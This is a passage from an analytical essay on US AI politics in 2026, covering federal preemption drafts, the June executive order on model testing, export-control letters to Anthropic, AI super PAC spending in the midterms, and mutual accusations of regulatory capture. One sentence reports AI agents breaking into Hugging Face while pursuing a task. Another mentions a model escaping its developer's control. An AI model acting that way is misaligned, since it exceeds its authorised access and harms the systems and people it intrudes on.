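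| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Overridden for three years | A federal framework | Not law by the November elections |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overridden | Duty of care and power to block models | Not law by the November elections |

In 2025 the supporters of preemption offered the states' defenders almost nothing in return. By September 2026 senators were discussing preemption in exchange for a duty to take care and a way to stop a dangerous release, the main elements of SB 1047. The two drafts were only proposals among dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Still, the investors might have done better to accept a modest federal law in 2025, when Republicans would have written it and the public was paying less attention.

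### Mythos and the June order

The administration changed course after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. By then Sacks had left his post. Bose reported for Reuters in March that he had reached the 130-day annual limit for special government employees. He had used part of his time in the post to loosen Biden-era restrictions on chip exports to China. He became co-chairman of the president's council of science advisers, whose members include Andreessen, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). The council can only recommend policy.

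On 2 June Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Officials would also design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer could help choose those partners. Anthropic had already limited an early version of Mythos to selected defenders, so the order partly turned a company's practice into government procedure.

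One clause stated that nothing in that section authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. The disclaimer reads like a concession to the people who had spent three years fighting licences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, noted that a major developer can decline to join a voluntary scheme. It also described a continuing shift from AI safety towards AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks. The classified test measured only hacking skill, so a model that helped to design a biological virus, or escaped its developer's control, might not be covered.

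Four days after the signing, Krishnan announced that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason but planned to start a policy institution outside government, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Trump was meanwhile considering whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, an idea at odds with the free-market position of the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

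### A secret letter and a delayed release

On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both from everyone. Checking every customer's nationality is hard for a company, and a mistake could have broken export law.

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a procedure explained in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Export rules normally list the goods that need a licence and the countries they can't go to without one. An "is informed" letter tells a single company that a particular item needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once, without public notice and comment. Separately, under the "deemed export" principle, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.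 According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this gave the order at least a plausible legal basis, unlike the government's attempt earlier in the year to brand Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the two sides were contesting in federal court. But the law was written for shipments and blueprints, and the Harvard Law Review essay raises the question of whether a model's answer to a foreigner is an export at all.

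The administration's use of a private letter against one company was also inconsistent with its own record. Chris McGuire pointed out on the podcast ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had published export controls on models and that the Trump administration was not enforcing them.

Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had limited the 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Altman announced the limited release on social media as "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

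The two interventions delayed access by 19 days and 12 days, which is short by the standards of most regulated industries. The method alarmed companies more than the delay did. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was now reeling. It reported that some people wished for regulation like that of Biden, whose order had not required developers to wait for permission.

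### Licensing without a licensing law

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no single step the government has taken amounts to licensing. Together, he says, the steps let the president decide what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public may have it. Companies can still refuse in theory, but after June they had all seen what happened to Anthropic.

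The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) discusses this secrecy in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare that October. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

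Conner worries most about favouritism. A president with secret criteria could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or choose a political party as a trusted partner. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, and he concedes that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos. He supports letting the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided Congress requires disclosure and companies can go to court.

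"Licensing" overstates what were one forced withdrawal and one negotiated delay. A licensing law would require every developer of a covered model to apply, and would set out grounds for refusal. Still, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department had used the reviews for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Asking the government before a major release had become normal for these three leading companies in about four months.

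### The October task force

Trump did not explain any of this as a change of mind about AI safety. In September he called the fear that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence a hoax and promised not to allow a slowdown (CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*). Sacks, still advising him, said worry about AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their own technology safe (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

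On 4 October Trump announced the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, would lead it with Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. Kupor directed the government's personnel office, but he had spent most of his career at a16z, where he was the first employee and a managing partner. His new role on AI was more senior than the one held by Krishnan, who also came from a16z and had left the White House.

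Curi describes an administration divided into factions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had quietly encouraged oversight, including the model reviews. Sacks and Michael feared that new rules would slow development or reduce competition among the leading companies. Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it. He and other officials preferred outside audits and reports to company boards, because they expected securities law to punish executives who misled investors. Securities law does constrain companies with shareholders, but it protects those shareholders rather than the people a model might harm.

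Wiles has since left her post. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the White House's undisputed manager of AI policy for the eight months before that. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027.

### Defeat, or another kind of state control?

Accelerationists arguably lost in 2026. The founders of e/acc had feared that the government would decide who could have powerful AI, and by July officials in Washington were choosing or approving the first users of new models. bayeslord had argued for spreading capability widely, but the policy was now to give it to trusted partners first. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical consultancy Stratfor, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win. Investors had used the same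 argument against Biden and California, but it did not stop the president they supported from imposing restrictions.

On another reading, accelerationists won the argument against AI legislation, and the government then controlled AI with little law to govern how it did so. Congress had passed no safety statute, so developers had no published federal standard, regulator or duty of care specific to AI. When a model frightened officials, they used powers they already had. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. An administration can use such discretion to speed AI up as well as to restrain it, and the same officials who held back GPT-5.6 were trying to get frontier models to national security staff as quickly as possible.

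This second reading fits the evidence better. A government that had adopted the safety movement's views would have wanted tests for more than hacking, and would probably not have called the fear of extinction a hoax. But the opponents of regulation did not necessarily cause the secret letters by defeating public rules. Commerce's export powers date from 2018, and a federal version of SB 1047 would not have repealed them. An AI statute with clear procedures might still have made officials less likely to improvise, and would have given Anthropic more to cite in court.

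The outcome was worse for the effective accelerationists than for the investors. Verdon had said that advanced AI must stay beyond the control of any single government. a16z had mainly complained about legal duties and their cost, and it still faced very few at the federal level. Government discretion also favours companies with access to the government, and few had better access than a16z. The arrangement is less attractive for the start-ups in whose name a16z lobbied. A founder can read a statute and hire a lawyer to explain the threshold, but can't comply with a framework that the government won't publish. For now, this matters only to the few start-ups able to train a model that could qualify.

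The government's AI testing centre has meanwhile developed closer ties to the White House. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). By November the centre had been renamed for the second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

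## What did the election money buy?

While officials in Washington were improvising reviews of new models, investors and AI companies were trying to influence who would sit in the next Congress. Every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate came up for election on 3 November 2026. The investors and companies spent mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs mostly buy advertisements supporting or opposing candidates.

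### A method borrowed from cryptocurrency

The method came from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by crypto companies and their investors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that in the 2024 elections Fairshake built up a huge fund, spent it on punishing candidates who wanted stricter rules, and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

Fairshake's most prominent target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent about $133 million on the 2024 elections, including $40 million on Brown's race. They also spent about $10 million each on helping two other Democrats win Senate seats. Brown lost, and Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Ohio voted for Trump by a wide margin on the same day, so Brown might have lost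 anyway. Fairshake could still influence other members of Congress if they thought it might have beaten him and worried that they could be next.

Fairshake also spent smaller sums in many races that its candidate was almost certain to win. This spending earned goodwill from future legislators and raised the network's success rate, though it could not change the results.

AI investors knew this method well. Duong (2026) notes in *big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections* that Andreessen's firm, a16z, and its executives have given heavily to both Fairshake and the main AI network, Leading the Future. The two networks share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of Molly White's spending tracker.

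### Who paid

Leading the Future began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. One of its super PACs, Think Big, spends on Democrats, and another, American Mission, on Republicans. A third, Building the Future, started running advertisements for supporters of data centres in October 2026. The network has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

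Andreessen and Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. These four people supplied about 93% of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed finds in the super PACs' filings.

In April 2026 the network gave a much higher figure, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total may include promised money and the non-profit's undisclosed income, so the filings are the safer guide to what the super PACs had. But the filings don't fully show where the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke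 disclosure rules.

Meta set up four committees of its own. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists one for state races in Texas and one for Illinois, which together had spent $1.9 million. The other two held $65 million but were dormant. It made sense for Meta to choose state politics because the states were passing the AI laws.

A few months after Leading the Future appeared, Public First formed to oppose it. Public First supports stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads the Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads Defending Our Values. Their parent is a non-profit, Public First Action. Anthropic has disclosed giving it $20 million.

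Sledge reports that Anthropic gave the non-profit millions of dollars on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition probably has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic's money pays for lobbying and policy advertisements, the non-profit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. The anonymous tracker counts another $30 million from donors whom the non-profit has not named. Anthropic's employees also gave directly to the super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.2 million in donations from these employees, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

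Groups that favoured safety rules had outspent the other side by late June, despite their opponents' wealth. They had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, while groups on Leading the Future's side had spent $22 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, the New York state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, much as crypto super PACs had targeted Sherrod Brown. Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the real contest was the party's primary on 23 June.

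Reports of the spending differ because they count different groups.

| Source | Whose spending it counts | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed | The two main networks | $13.2 million | $8.2 million |
| Sataua | The two main networks | About $15 million | More than $8.1 million |
| Rogelberg | All pro-safety super PACs, and Leading the Future | $19 million | $8 million |

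Sledge's total of $21.3 million matches the first row almost exactly. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, also gives a figure of more than $40 million, but that covers all outside spending on the race. The sources give similar totals for the money spent against Bores, but the total spent for him ranges from $13 million to $19 million, depending on how many groups are included.

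Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who got 39% of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third.

Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, who lost to Lasher, but it is doubtful that this spending decided the race. Lasher was the favourite, and Bores's supporters in the AI world outspent his opponents there by about two to one. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also contributed $10 million to help Lasher. Counting his contribution, about $18 million went towards defeating Bores and up to $19 million towards electing him, so the two sides' spending may largely have cancelled out.

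The result looks worse for Leading the Future because the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The network had spent more than a fifth of its election money on the race. On the night of the primary, Lasher told the two AI companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

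Public First also did badly, putting more than half its election money into one candidate, who lost. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of regulation.

### The general election

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to White. This was a record for the industry but only about 2% of all outside spending on House and Senate races, which Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts at $3.69 billion.

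Their money helped Democrats more than Republicans, by $50.2 million to $28.8 million. But these figures include spending in primaries, where the money helps one Democrat against another without helping the party. The New York race probably accounts for about half of the Democratic total.

After New York, the networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to general-election races whose outcome was in doubt. White's guide reports that 72% of the money went to competitive races, but it includes crypto money as well as AI money, and competitive primaries as well as general elections. Both figures can be right, because the AI groups fought hard in the spring and early summer and mostly avoided close races in the autumn.

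South Carolina was the exception. Leading the Future's committees backed the Republican senator Darline Graham through her primary runoff and the general election. Estimates of their spending range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, partly because some counts were made later than others. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used this support against Graham in advertisements that called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

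On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Data centres are warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, using a lot of electricity and often water. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their community. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, far more than all the AI super PACs spent in total.

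These votes were a serious defeat for the industry but not quite a victory for the AI safety movement. Voters who object to higher electricity bills do not necessarily support audits of frontier models. They might be satisfied if the companies built their own power stations, which would not make the models any less dangerous.

### Why a win rate misleads

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided the races into two groups. Where Fairshake's candidate was already the clear or likely favourite, the network won 74 out of 74. Where the race was competitive, it won 10 out of 18. This adds up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly different from Fairshake's own count:

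(74 + 10) / 92 = 91%

Suppose that Fairshake's money had no effect on anyone. The 74 favourites would still have won. If the 18 close races had gone like coin tosses, Fairshake would have won about nine of them:

(74 + 9) / 92 = 90%

A fund whose spending had no effect would therefore have a success rate of about 90%. Even if its candidates had lost every close race, the rate would have been 80%. The rate mainly measures how many safe candidates a group chooses to support. Ten wins in the 18 close races is weak evidence that the money helped, because 18 coin tosses would produce ten or more heads about 41% of the time.

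The rate also gives every race equal weight. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races, including Ohio, the most expensive of all. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported losing campaigns.

The AI networks had fewer close races. The table lists seven that appear in Sataua's article or in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The networks spent the money during the primaries in North Carolina, Alabama and Nebraska.

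| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | – | Andrews (D) |
| Florida 25 | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Montana 1 | $590,000 for Flint (R) | – | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1 | $509,000 for Buckhout (R) | – | Davis (D) |
| Alabama 2 | – | $960,000 for Marques (R) | Figures (D) |
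| Colorado 8 | – | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of four races, and only about 4% of the money it spent on them went to a winner. But it spent money in 50 races. If it had succeeded in the other 46, it could claim 47 out of 50, or 94%, counting Bores's defeat as a success.

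Public First got the result it wanted in two of its four close races, with about a third of its money in those races on the winning side. Its record over the whole year is worse. Shortly before the election, Citation Needed had counted $23.3 million of Public First's spending in 14 races. At least $15 million of that went to Bores, Singer and Marques, who all lost. Public First backed few safe candidates, which makes a high win rate harder to achieve but doesn't mean that its money was less effective than its rival's.

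### AI money or the swing to the Democrats?

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Democrats won control of Congress. This could explain most of the table without any reference to AI. A Democrat won all six races in which a Democrat was one of the two main candidates. In Nebraska, the Republican faced an independent. So a candidate's party predicts the results very well, and knowing which AI network supported the candidate adds almost nothing. Public First called the election a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation, but two of the Republicans it had supported also lost.

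Other rich donors to Republican causes had the same experience. Crypto groups spent more than $170 million and lost several of their most prominent races, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that two billionaires, Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, lost as candidates themselves.

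Sherrod Brown's return to the Senate is a rough test of how much such money can do. Crypto groups spent $40 million on his 2024 race, which he lost, and $64 million to keep him out in 2026, when he won. He had a different opponent the second time and the national mood had changed, which seems to have mattered more than the extra $24 million.

Newsweek argues that AI did matter. It had rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters. That figure needs to be compared with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also about 87%, enthusiasm for AI made no difference. The effects of party and AI views are also hard to separate, because Newsweek's scores show that Republicans in Congress were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats.

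Polls suggest that AI was a growing concern but seldom the main one. Rogelberg reported in June that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, had found AI rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue, though it still ranked 29th out of 39. Data centres became more prominent after that, and they may have influenced voters through the cost of living, which voters already cared about. South Carolina is the most likely place for AI money to have changed votes, where it probably hurt the candidate who received it. But the Democrats also took Senate seats from Republicans in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, so Andrews might have won without the slogan.

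### Fear, attention and enemies

A super PAC can succeed without winning many seats if it makes politicians afraid to offend it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future wanted to punish lawmakers who promoted state AI rules. Kovacevich said this warned other politicians that they would become targets if they led a push for regulation without the industry's input. Public First was signalling that politicians who led such a push could count on its support.

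Evidence that the warning worked is hard to find, partly because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record. But several politicians ignored the warning. On the night Bores lost, Lasher promised to regulate AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described the candidates who wanted safety regulation as "far from silenced" after the June primaries. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. He won three weeks later, although a conservative AI group had spent about $1 million on his opponent.

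Leading the Future also moderated its choice of candidates. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, so it is no longer much of a threat to sponsors of such bills.

The crypto industry offers better, though still weak, evidence that election money can affect policy. White notes that three Democrats who received about $1 million each from crypto groups in 2026 had voted for both of the industry's most important bills. This shows that the industry rewards legislators who support it. The spending records don't show whether any of the three voted that way because they hoped for the industry's support, feared its opposition, or simply agreed with the bills.

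The spending drew attention to AI, which Leading the Future did not want. Bores told Sledge that the campaign against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". It also provoked other groups into spending. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, had spent $1.2 million by mid-October against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Another new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million of spending. Public First gave a further $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

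The campaign angered OpenAI employees, among others. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, but at the end of September he told staff that he no longer would. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Ron Conway, an investor who had given $500,000, regretted it, according to his adviser. The network reported no new donations for the third quarter.

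In early October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated the remark as an admission of failure. Altman spoke a month before the general election, so he can only have been judging the primaries and the damage to the industry's reputation. He also had reason to distance OpenAI from a campaign that its president had helped fund and its staff disliked. Still, the November results gave him no reason to change his mind.

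Andreessen and Horowitz may have reached a different conclusion. They gave all of the $25 million that Leading the Future raised in the first quarter of 2026. Unlike Conway, they have not publicly expressed regret for their gifts. The network finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, and Hashim expects it to return in 2028 with a more partisan plan.

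## How did each side attack the other's motives, and how did safety advocates respond?

The election spending gave each side new evidence for its three-year-old accusation that the other was arguing for its own profit. Opponents of regulation said safety campaigners were helping a few large laboratories shut out competitors, while safety campaigners said investors were casting doubt on a danger because taking it seriously would cost them money. Neither accusation can show how dangerous AI is, because people with a selfish motive can still be right about AI. But both accusations involve claims about who gains from a law, and one way to check those claims is to look at how the companies behave.

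### Baptists and bootleggers

A week after the extinction statement, Andreessen (2023) made the best-known version of the regulatory capture charge in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used a model from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, got more customers when the legal shops closed. A politician could use the Baptists' moral argument to justify a law that helped the bootleggers.

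In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thought the bootleggers usually win. On a podcast that summer, he said big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in which nobody could do business without "fleets of lawyers", according to Fortune (2023). The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* adds that legislators who know little about AI ask the companies for help, so the companies end up writing the rules.

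The bootlegger analogy is flawed because a bootlegger profits by ignoring the law, while an AI company would have to obey the rules it asked for. The company would gain only if compliance cost its rivals more.

Andreessen also stretched the word "bootlegger" to cover anyone with a salary or grant for studying AI risk, and said such people "are paid to be doomers". This charge is almost impossible to refute, because anyone who warns about AI can be dismissed as naive if unpaid and corrupt if paid. By the same reasoning, a16z's lobbyists would be bootleggers too. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of Andreessen's links about people paid to attack AI and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits as well as some concerns.

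Andreessen accepted that attacking motives was not enough. His main argument on the merits was that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. But a program can do damage while pursuing a task without being alive, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Which companies supported which bills

If the charge of regulatory capture is right, the largest developers should support rules that burden smaller rivals and oppose exemptions for those rivals. The charge fails for rules that apply only to large developers if those developers oppose them.

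| Proposal | Small developers | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing, 2023 | No agreed exemption | OpenAI | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Exempt below $100 million per model | Anthropic, tentatively; Elon Musk of xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| SB 53, 2025 | Full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |

OpenAI's early support for licensing best fits the charge that AI companies back safety rules to entrench themselves. In Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, which would entrench them further. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, replied that rules for frontier models would burden companies like OpenAI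 and Anthropic and so help smaller ones. Either could be right, depending on whether the law exempts small developers.

The Californian bills are weak evidence for the charge. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 even though it spared nearly every start-up. Anthropic fits the charge best, since it backed both bills and stood to gain from SB 53, but only against other very large companies. Its co-founder Jack Clark had also opposed licensing in June 2023, saying that it "looks like picking winners", although licensing was the proposal most likely to protect Anthropic. The changes Anthropic requested to SB 1047 reduced the burden on every developer the bill covered.

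The charge could still become true if legislators later lowered the thresholds, but that would be more a reason to watch future amendments closely than to reject these bills.

### Who paid for Washington's AI advisers

Politico's main finding was that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The charity is close to effective altruism and is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows in 2022. Each of the three senators leading the majority leader's work on AI had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, who was proposing licences, had one who came straight from OpenAI.

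Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a Georgetown University think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation in spring 2023. That April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet.

Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, whose president was married to Open Philanthropy's former chief executive. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it did not choose fellows for their beliefs or direct them to particular offices. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider applicants who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed "ideological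 diversity". Open Philanthropy denied that money motivated it or the people it funded, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work.

The investigation showed that one donor was paying for a large share of the AI expertise available to Congress, which had little of its own, but it did not show that any fellow had written a rule to enrich Anthropic or OpenAI.

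Most of the researchers who criticised the network to Politico wanted more regulation and shared the AI ethics camp's worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Within days, Fortune (2023) reported that the network was "covertly wielding influence", and *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several new policy groups also had links to effective altruism.

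Opponents of regulation later adopted this criticism. In September 2025 a16z blamed "well-funded advocacy networks" for AI regulation and said their backers often had a vested interest in slowing competition, but did not name any. That November, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* revived the Horizon story for conservative readers, with the same quotation from Stretton. Criticism from the left also continued. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members. One of its examples is the fundraising body Manifund, which hired Caroline Ellison, a former Bankman-Fried executive with a fraud conviction.

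### Sacks against Anthropic

By October 2025 the White House was making the charge. 404 Media reported that Clark had published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature" that people must learn to tame. On 14 October Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

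Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman publicly defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). A week after the accusation, Amodei stressed that he agreed with Vance about using AI to help people (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). He also thought the company should speak honestly about risks as well as benefits, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

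A better answer was that SB 53, which Anthropic had just supported, exempted almost every start-up from its full requirements. Many start-ups also pay for access to Claude, so Anthropic would lose customers if it ruined them. One company could not account for a national frenzy of AI legislation, since a16z itself had counted more than 1,000 AI bills across the 50 states and the federal government.

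Sacks would have a slightly stronger case now, because Anthropic has since given $20 million to Public First. But in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so any attempt to capture its regulators had plainly failed by then. In August Sacks repeated the accusation and said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this, according to Fortune (2026). The administration also began to attack effective altruism by name for spreading "doom". Critics called this a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

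### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, demanding documents about their funding. The subpoenas were part of its defence against Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from converting into a for-profit company.

One subpoena went to Encode, the youth group that had called for licensing in 2023 and was now campaigning for SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought the papers to his home. OpenAI demanded his private messages with Californian legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate supporters of the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

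OpenAI had some reason to ask Encode about Musk, since Encode had filed a brief in the case. It is less clear why OpenAI needed Encode's conversations with legislators.

After NBC News reported on the legal demands, OpenAI complained privately about who had paid the reporter, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). The reporter had a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, and Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, both help fund the center. NBC added a disclosure. The center said it never directs its fellows' coverage and accused OpenAI of attacking the funding because it could not answer the findings. Tani, who edits Semafor's media coverage, thinks editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by a group with a point of view. NBC should have disclosed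 the connection from the start, but OpenAI's complaint gave no reason to doubt the article's facts.

### Doubt for profit

Safety advocates prefer a comparison with oil companies. Felix De Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that companies like Exxon had lied about fossil fuels. He concluded that campaigners should not trust the AI industry or let it "set the narrative".

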